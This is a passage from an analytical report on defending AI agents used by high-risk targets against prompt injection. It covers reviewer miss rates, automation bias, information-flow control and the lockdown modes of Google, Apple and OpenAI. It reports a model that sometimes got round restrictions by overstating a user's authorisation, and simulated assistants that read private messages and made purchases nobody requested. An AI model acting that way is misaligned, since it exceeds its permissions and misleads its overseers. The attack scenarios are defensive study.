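If p is 1 per cent and d is 5 per cent, an attacker with unlimited attempts has a 17 per cent chance of succeeding. Without alarms, that chance would approach 100 per cent as the attempts increased.

The same reasoning changes the value of a human reviewer. Out of 1,000 attempts, about ten fool the agent, and a reviewer who catches nine in ten harmful actions stops nine of those. If the first catch leads to a suspension and an investigation, the attacker wins only if the reviewer misses the first harmful action. The chance of that is 10 per cent, however many attempts the attacker makes. If the reviewer just refuses the request and lets the agent carry on, the attacker's chance rises to 63 per cent by the thousandth attempt. What happens after a refusal may therefore matter more than whether the reviewer catches nine in ten or eight.

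Shutting an attacker out is harder in practice. The attacker may come back under another name, or may want the agent suspended, since an agent that helps run a power grid does no good while it is switched off. A failed prompt injection also often leaves no visible sign, because the agent ignores the planted text and finishes its work, so somebody has to record such attempts and look for patterns.

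Alarms are also less useful against an attacker who tries many organisations once each. Anthropic gives the example of one malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes, where each recipient sees only one attempt. An attacker who wants one president's route or one laboratory's model weights has to keep trying the same defender, who then has more chances to notice.

### How well people catch an agent that oversteps

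The assumed reviewer who catches nine in ten harmful actions may be too good. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 American adults who didn't work in software. Each supervised an AI assistant through 18 actions in a simulated day of emails, travel and shopping. Eleven actions were necessary for the tasks. The other seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages, deleting an old timesheet or buying a $25 lounge pass. Yan compared three arrangements:

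| Arrangement | Requests per person | Unrequested actions that went ahead | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person decides on every action | 18.0 | 40.3% | 142 seconds |
| A model screens actions and refers some to the person | 10.0 | 46.1% | 120 seconds |
| The person sets general rules beforehand | 10.9 | 60.4% | 129 seconds |

People who decided on every action stopped about 60 per cent of the unrequested actions and allowed 94 per cent of the necessary ones, spending about eight seconds on each decision. Some of the unrequested actions they allowed were fairly harmless, such as ringing the airport to confirm a flight, which 88 per cent approved. Excluding that action, they allowed about a third of the unrequested ones. They were most careful about a public post saying that the user was travelling, which only 21 per cent allowed.

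In the second arrangement, the model referred ten actions to the person, including all seven unrequested ones. People still approved nearly half of the unrequested actions, even though they saw far fewer requests than those who decided on every action. Seeing fewer requests didn't noticeably improve their judgement, at least in a session this short.

The third arrangement did worst because people rarely decided in advance what to allow or forbid. They could tell the assistant to allow a kind of action, ask each time or never do it, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When it asked, they approved 66.8 per cent of the unrequested actions. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel they had already taken precautions, but the experiment can't show why. Recruitment also wasn't fully random, because Yan added people to this group later to even out the numbers. The difference from approving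 every action is statistically reliable, but the difference from the model's screening isn't after Yan corrects for multiple comparisons.

People felt in control under all three arrangements, so an organisation can't judge its approval process by asking reviewers whether they feel in control.

If an attack gets past an agent 1 per cent of the time and the reviewer then misses 40 per cent of those, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is about 33 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the reviewer who catches nine in ten. These figures are only a rough guide to how trained officers would perform. Yan's participants were volunteers in a simulation with nothing of their own at risk, but nobody was trying to deceive them. The assistant overstepped on its own initiative and described each action in plain language, whereas an attacker would try to make the request look routine. In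 Dziemian and colleagues' competition, the harmful actions were deliberately close to the agent's normal work.

Also, seven of the 18 actions that Yan's participants saw were unrequested, whereas a real reviewer might approve 200 requests a day for a year before seeing one from an attacker. The study didn't test how well people review requests when almost all of them are genuine, but long stretches without an attack are unlikely to make them more careful.

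Reviewing an action before it happens is still better than reading about it afterwards. In most of the scenarios Dziemian and colleagues used, a person who read only the agent's final message would have had no reason to suspect a successful attack. An AI judge usually decided whether the message revealed the attack, so this result doesn't directly measure what people notice. But it suggests that someone "on the loop" needs the record of the agent's actions as well as its summary.

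That record also has to come from outside the agent. Anthropic's monitoring found that Fable 5.1 worked around restrictions in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the completions checked, sometimes by overstating what a user had authorised.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and to discount evidence against it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises some older experiments. In a 1999 study of flight tasks, people followed automated recommendations they wouldn't have made themselves, and cross-checked less when they had automation. In 2019 Green and Chen asked people to make pretrial decisions with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score didn't make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened racial disparities. A 2020 study found that dermatologists became less accurate when an AI showed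 them a wrong answer.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds similar effects with newer AI, including in medical diagnosis, but says their size seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) helps explain why results differ. Nine of the studies it reviewed found automation bias and four didn't. Many of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in the task and an incentive to finish quickly. The other four all tested experts on work that suited them. The evidence of bias was much weaker in the studies that found it among experts doing their normal work.

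This is encouraging for the proposed rule, because a laboratory or a protective service can choose expert reviewers and hold them responsible. It is also a reason not to apply Yan's 40 per cent directly to those reviewers. But expertise doesn't remove the danger, since the trained Patriot crews of 2003 still accepted their software's mistakes.

### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face and co-authors Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper from August 2026, that the problem gets worse over time. They write that "oversight degrades the overseer." Their argument starts from what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less its operators practise, so they are least prepared when it fails and they have to take over.

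According to Mitchell and colleagues, AI agents make this harder because the user has to get work done and supervise the agent at the same time. The agent produces plans, messages and actions faster than anyone can follow, so people develop approval fatigue or look for shortcuts. One study found that experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its automated tests. An attacker who knew about these habits could exploit both.

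User approvals may also create a feedback loop, because developers often train AI models on people's reactions. If tired users approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, and developers count each approval as a success, training could produce agents whose work is even harder to question. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk and don't claim to have measured it.

Their evidence is uneven. It includes research on lost skills, reports from individual programmers and an early study that found less brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. Much of it concerns people who use AI to do their work rather than people who review what an AI does. It makes it plausible that someone who stops planning motorcade routes will get worse at judging them, but it doesn't show that an officer who reviews an agent's routes for six months will catch a smaller share of the bad ones. An experiment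 that measured the same reviewers' detection rates over months would be much stronger evidence.

Mitchell and colleagues reply to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They say that judging a search result is far easier than keeping track of an agent carrying out a long plan, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The first point is convincing, but the second is less so because newer agents may also make fewer mistakes that a person needs to catch. That would give reviewers less work, but also less practice.

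The paper suggests strengthening human control by rotating staff, enforcing breaks, having reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's, and making sure that nobody approves work they benefit from. Reviewers should also regularly do the underlying task without AI. Officers protecting a head of state, for example, could plan some routes by hand and compare them with the software's.

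Its most useful suggestion for likely targets may be to plant known errors in the agent's work and see whether reviewers catch them. If a laboratory slipped 50 false transfer requests into a year's work and its reviewers approved 15, it would have a measured miss rate of 30 per cent instead of a guess. Planting requests would also make bad ones more common, which might keep reviewers alert. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers might misuse the results. Staff may also learn to spot the planted errors without getting better at spotting real attacks.

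### Fixed policies that reduce the need for approval

Researchers at Microsoft have tested a way to ask people for fewer decisions without giving attackers more room. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, start from a method called information-flow control. It attaches a label to every piece of data an agent handles and applies fixed rules to the labels:

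1. Data from the user counts as trusted, and material that an outsider could have altered, such as an incoming email, counts as untrusted.
2. Anything the agent derives from untrusted data is also untrusted.
3. Before the agent does anything consequential, software outside the model checks whether untrusted data could have influenced the decision.
4. If not, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the software blocks it or asks a person.

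A separate rule lets the agent send data only to people who are allowed to read it. The agent can pass along an untrusted email without reading it, but if it opens the email, the software treats its later decisions as untrusted. These restrictions are fixed, though a human can approve exceptions.

Earlier systems of this kind completed up to 30 per cent fewer tasks on a standard test than an unprotected agent. Kolluri and colleagues argue that this comparison was unfair, because the protected agent got no human help, while the unprotected agent would in practice need a person to approve every consequential action. They therefore measure autonomy by both the number of human decisions an agent needs for the tasks it completes and the share of tasks it can complete with at most a given number of human decisions, which can be zero.

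They also built an agent, Prudentia, that knows the rules and plans around them. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, the agents gave these results with OpenAI's o3-mini model:

| Agent | Human decisions needed | Tasks completed with no human decision |
|---|---|---|
| Person approves every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Basic information-flow control | 32.4 | 35.5% |
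| Fides, an earlier Microsoft system | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

Prudentia thus needed about a third as many human decisions as the ordinary agent and completed a similar share of tasks. With a different model, o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 decisions, compared with 36.8 for Fides, but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2 per cent, compared with 75.7).

Prudentia did even better on WASP, a test in which agents use copies of two websites. Attackers diverted the ordinary agent in 14.6 to 61.1 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the site. No attack on Prudentia succeeded, and it needed no human decisions. It also completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent with every model, partly because planted instructions no longer confused it. But the tasks were only to post a comment or vote for a post, which the agent could do without reading anything untrusted.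 An agent asked to carry out the instructions in an email can't avoid reading untrusted text so easily.

For such cases, Prudentia can ask the user to vouch for the whole email, so an email that lists ten jobs needs one decision instead of ten. This saves time but makes a mistake more harmful, because a user who vouches for a malicious email has in effect approved every job in it. A laboratory could reasonably allow this for booking meeting rooms and forbid it for moving model weights.

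Kolluri and colleagues assume that a person who reviews a harmful action always stops it, which Yan's results make hard to believe. This assumption favours the ordinary agent at least as much as the agent that needs fewer approvals, because the ordinary agent relies on people for every consequential action. If reviewers miss some attacks, the agent that needs fewer approvals should gain an advantage, unless each of its approvals covers much more. The researchers recognise that attackers may try to manipulate what the reviewer sees, and leave the design of a safer approval screen for later work.

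These results weaken the proposed rule's assumption that more security requires less autonomy. An agent that can't act on a stranger's instructions can safely do more by itself, at least as far as prompt injection is concerned. But information-flow control doesn't stop the model from misunderstanding its task or inventing facts, so people may still need to approve some actions.

The method also depends on correctly labeling inputs as trusted or untrusted. An agent that sorts a president's mail can treat every letter as untrusted and still put it in the right pile. A route planner has to rely on outside reports of traffic and road closures, so an officer would still need to approve its routes. On a power grid, somebody has to decide whether to trust a sensor that an attacker might have altered.

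Kolluri and colleagues assume that the user can be trusted completely, which would be a mistake at an AI laboratory. An insider, or a thief with an employee's login, could order a transfer of model weights, and the order would pass every check because it would be labeled as trusted. A second person who asked why the transfer was necessary might still stop it.

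## Products that switch off AI functions for likely targets

Google, Apple and OpenAI each offer people at high risk of attack a setting that makes a product safer by limiting what it can do. These settings are the closest existing practice to the proposed rule. They are blunter than information-flow control, which tries to protect an agent without taking away its abilities.

### Google's and Apple's forerunners

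In 2016, suspected Russian spies broke into the email account of an aide to US presidential candidate Hillary Clinton and leaked the messages. According to the news site MacSurfer, Google responded the next year with its Advanced Protection Program. Sophos (2017) reported that the intended users included campaign staff, journalists with confidential sources and people in abusive relationships, but that anyone with a personal Google account could join for free.

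Members of Google's Advanced Protection Program sign in with a physical security key or a passkey, a login credential stored on a device, so a stolen password alone won't let an attacker in. At launch, the programme stopped other companies' apps from reading members' Gmail messages and Drive files, even on iPhones, according to iTnews' *Google offers stronger security for targeted users*. Google has since loosened this restriction. Google's *Protect users with the Advanced Protection Program* lists Apple's mail apps and Mozilla Thunderbird as trusted by default, and an organisation's administrators can approve others. Another company's AI agent would presumably need the same approval to read a member's email.

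By March 2020, Google had yet to see anyone in the programme phished, meaning tricked into giving an attacker access, even when attackers targeted them repeatedly. Gidwani (2020), who managed a security team at Google, reported this in *Identifying vulnerabilities and protecting you from phishing*. Google can count only the attacks it detects, but few others could see as many. The security keys probably explain most of this result, so it is little evidence of the benefit of removing functions.

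Apple (2022) announced Lockdown Mode as a defence against mercenary spyware, which private companies develop for governments to break into people's devices. The mode blocks calls from people the user has never contacted, wired connections while an iPhone is locked, and most message attachments other than images. It also turns off some complex web features. Apple doubled its rewards, to a maximum of $2 million, for researchers who found a way around these limits.

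In March 2026 Apple said it knew of no successful mercenary spyware attack on a device in Lockdown Mode, according to MacRumors' *Apple Says No iPhone in Lockdown Mode Has Ever Been Hacked* (2026). Amnesty International's security lab hadn't seen one either. Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates spyware, has confirmed at least two cases in which the mode blocked an attack.

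The two blocked attacks are stronger evidence than the lack of known infections, which is hard to interpret without knowing how many targets use Lockdown Mode. Suppose investigators had found 50 infected iPhones and the mode made no difference to the risk of infection. If 2 per cent of targets had turned it on, there would be a 36 per cent chance that none of the 50 phones had it on. If 10 per cent had turned it on, the chance would be only 0.5 per cent.

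### What OpenAI's Lockdown Mode disables

OpenAI gave the same name to a ChatGPT setting that it launched on 13 February 2026. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the intended users as a small group, "such as executives or security teams at prominent organizations". The setting was at first available only on plans for large organisations, education and healthcare. *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Millions of Eligible Users* (Jungco, 2026) reports that OpenAI extended it in June to personal accounts, including free ones, and to small-business accounts.

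The setting is meant to stop prompt injection from leaking data. The software developer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an AI system that holds private data, reads untrusted material and can send data out. An attacker needs all three to steal anything, and Willison (2026) argues that the ability to send data out is by far the easiest to restrict without making the system much less useful. That is the one OpenAI chose. In early December 2026 its help page, OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, gave these rules:

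| Function | With Lockdown Mode on |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Stored copies of pages only, which may be out of date |
| Agent mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks by itself | Off |
| Deep research, which compiles long reports from many sources | Off |
| Images in ordinary answers | May not appear; ChatGPT may not fetch them from the web |
| Network access for code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editor | Off |
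| Downloading files to analyse | Off, but users can upload files themselves |
| Connected apps on personal and small-business accounts | No live access or changes where these conflict with the mode's protections |
| Connected apps in managed workplaces | Administrators decide |
| Memory, file uploads, shared conversations, image generation | Unchanged |
| Network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | Unchanged |

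The personal-finance and shopping-agent features are also unavailable. A separate setting controls whether OpenAI may train its models on conversations, and the mode doesn't change it.

In a managed workplace, an administrator creates a Lockdown Mode role and assigns people or groups to it. If someone also has another role that allows a blocked function, the block still applies. Administrators choose which apps remain available and what ChatGPT may do in each one. OpenAI advises them to enable only apps they trust, and to let ChatGPT make changes in an app only if they are confident that no attacker could see the result.

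With the mode on, a prompt injection in an uploaded file or a stored web page can still reach the model and lead to a wrong answer, and OpenAI doesn't guarantee that data can't leak. According to TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment*, researchers reported a flaw in November 2026 that had let data out despite the mode, and OpenAI patched it.

For a president's staff, Lockdown Mode would make it harder for a prompt injection to send a motorcade route to an outsider, but the injection could still change the route, so an officer would have to check it. The mode would help a grid operator less, because the main danger is a wrong command. The equivalent protection for a grid would be to remove the agent's ability to open circuit breakers. An AI laboratory's main worry is theft, which is closer to what the mode is meant to prevent, but its engineers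 are likely to rely on coding agents, and the mode doesn't restrict Codex's network access.

### Taking away the power to approve

Users can normally approve network access for code written in Canvas. In Lockdown Mode, OpenAI removes both the network access and the human approval step for the people it considers most at risk. A rule that only required more approval would have kept both.

Switching off AI functions for likely targets makes sense if people often approve actions they shouldn't. Participants in Yan's experiment approved about 40 per cent of the actions they hadn't requested. Willison likes the restrictions because no AI model evaluates them, so an attacker can't get around them by manipulating a model.

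The mode does increase human control in another way, because users have to do some of the work themselves. Without agent mode, for example, ChatGPT could advise an executive's assistant about flights, but the assistant would have to book them. Manual operation like this takes longer than approving an AI's actions, but it gives the person a better chance of noticing that something is wrong.

Personal users can still turn the mode off for a single chat, and iPhone users can exempt a website they trust. The model cannot lift the restriction itself, but an attacker could try to persuade the user to do so. An organisation with something very valuable to protect should probably require someone other than the user to grant exceptions.

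### Who decides that someone is a target

Apple says its Lockdown Mode is for people who might face sophisticated attacks "because of who they are or what they do". Google's advice to administrators lists likely targets such as political campaigns, celebrities, journalists, law firms and cryptocurrency companies. It also includes the administrators, presumably because their accounts control other people's. Both companies are judging how attractive people and organisations are as targets, much as plant-security teams do with refineries, but without scoring them.

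OpenAI began with a similar description, but its help page now recommends the mode for people and organisations that handle sensitive data, which is closer to a rule based on stakes. In a post that Willison quotes, Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, combined the two approaches by mentioning who people are, what they work on and what data they have.

With all three products, users or their administrators decide whether to turn the protection on. Since OpenAI opened its mode to personal accounts, people with those accounts can choose for themselves how much risk to accept. A dissident can use the mode without having to convince a company of the danger, but a minister's adviser with a personal account can just as easily ignore it. Under the proposed rule, likely targets *should* have more restricted AI, so someone would need the power to require it, as an employer can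 by assigning staff to a role.

OpenAI does require some users to turn on a related setting. *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) describes stricter login rules for people at increased risk, such as journalists and elected officials. Under these rules, they can't sign in with a password or recover an account by email, and OpenAI's support staff can't help them if they lose their recovery methods. Since 1 June, individuals with special access to OpenAI's most capable models for cybersecurity work have had to turn this setting on. But the setting restricts how people log in, so it isn't a precedent for requiring them to give up AI functions.

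OpenAI may also come to see some restrictions as temporary. It labels certain network features "Elevated Risk" and plans to remove each label once its safeguards are good enough for general use. That decision depends on how vulnerable the feature is, regardless of who uses it. Willison points out that Lockdown Mode's existence implies that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect anyone against a determined data thief. If so, ordinary users may need some of these restrictions too.

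### People who don't know they are targets

Leaving the choice to users works only if they can judge their own risk. The only public figure for uptake appears to date from around late 2019, when Google said Advanced Protection had more than 15,000 users, according to MacSurfer. In 2019, Google sent almost 40,000 warnings about government-backed attacks, Gidwani reported. The figures aren't directly comparable, because some accounts may have received several warnings and some Advanced Protection users none, but they suggest many targets hadn't joined.

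Misjudged risk is only one possible reason people didn't join Google's Advanced Protection Program. In January 2020 Google admitted in *Enroll in the new Advanced Protection Program in an instant* that it hadn't made joining easy enough. Others may have known the danger and decided the restrictions were too much trouble.

Companies can help because they see attacks that their users don't. In 2021, Google offered free security keys to 10,000 high-risk users. Around the same time, it warned roughly 14,000 Gmail users of a campaign it attributed to a state-backed group, according to eSecurity Planet's *Google Sending Security Keys to 10,000 Users at High Risk of Attack*. Apple sends similar warnings about spyware, and it sent an unusually large number in August 2026. One recipient was a Ukrainian soldier who knew of other recipients in the military, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's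 *Apple mass-alerts users to mercenary spyware*. The alerts went to users in 110 countries, and Lockdown Mode was among the recommended responses, according to TechRepublic's *Apple Warns Users in 110 Countries of Mercenary Spyware*.

A warning like this is much better evidence than a user's own guess. But it comes only after somebody has attempted an attack, and perhaps succeeded, so people who have never received one can't conclude that they are safe.

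### Attacks through colleagues

There is good evidence that attackers who can't reach a well-protected person sometimes try someone close to them instead. One in five accounts that Google warned in 2019 faced repeated attacks, and Gidwani says that attackers who fail may try a different lure, another account or an associate of the target. She doesn't say how often they choose an associate, or whether Advanced Protection makes that more likely.

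Administrators can reduce this problem by assigning Lockdown Mode to everyone who handles the same information. OpenAI's example of executives could be misleading, because an executive's assistant may see nearly all the same documents and get more email from strangers. People in Lockdown Mode can still share conversations, and a colleague who copies one into an ordinary chat puts the data back at risk.

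### Whether the setting attracts attackers

Turning on a special protection might also signal to attackers that a person has something to hide. Access Now, a digital rights group that runs a helpline for people at risk, explains in its guide *Apple Lockdown Mode* that websites can easily detect the mode because some web features are missing. The group speculates that attackers might then look for weaknesses in other companies' apps on the phone.

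The little evidence there is points the other way. MacRumors reports that Google researchers found spyware that checked for Lockdown Mode and stopped if it was on, apparently to avoid leaving traces. Spyware makers have a strong reason to be cautious, because they have to develop a new method if a company discovers theirs and fixes the flaw. When Apple announced the mode, Ron Deibert, the director of Citizen Lab, predicted that it would raise spyware makers' costs (Fortune, 2022). The spyware's behaviour fits that prediction, though the people behind it may have tried to reach the same target another way.

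When more people use the mode, attackers also learn less from seeing that someone has turned it on. Suppose 50 people worth attacking use it. If 1,000 other people use it too, about 5 per cent of its users are worth attacking. If 50,000 others do, the share falls to about 0.1 per cent. This is an argument for offering the mode to everyone, even if most people don't need it.

ChatGPT's mode is probably harder for websites to detect than Apple's. In this mode, ChatGPT reads stored copies of pages, so its browsing sends no live request that a website could examine.

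### What likely targets give up

Users of these modes lose useful functions. ChatGPT in Lockdown Mode "loses most of what makes its agent and research features useful", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*. Apple's mode is less drastic. Access Now says that some websites load more slowly and that users have to download PDFs to read them, but its early tests found no significant extra battery drain.

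It is harder to say whether the protection is worth the loss. Stuckey thinks it is for people at elevated risk, but he works for the company that offers it. The answer probably depends on who else can do the work, so the same restriction can hurt a less powerful target more. A president can ask an aide to research a subject by hand, while a journalist who investigates corruption alone may have relied on deep research because they had no aide.

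People would lose fewer functions if they used the mode only for sensitive work, and Jungco suggests that organisations may need to define when employees should turn it on. But people would then have to recognise sensitive work before they start, and an ordinary chat may still have access to connected email and files. Google gave members of its programme some functions back by adding trusted mail apps, without opening their accounts to every app.

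OpenAI's announcement and help page don't include figures for how many people use Lockdown Mode or how many leaks it has prevented. Comparing leaks between people who do and don't use it could be misleading, because those who turn it on are probably more careful and may also face more attacks. A fairer test would be to run the same prompt injections and everyday tasks with the mode on and off, then count the leaks it prevented and the tasks it made impossible.
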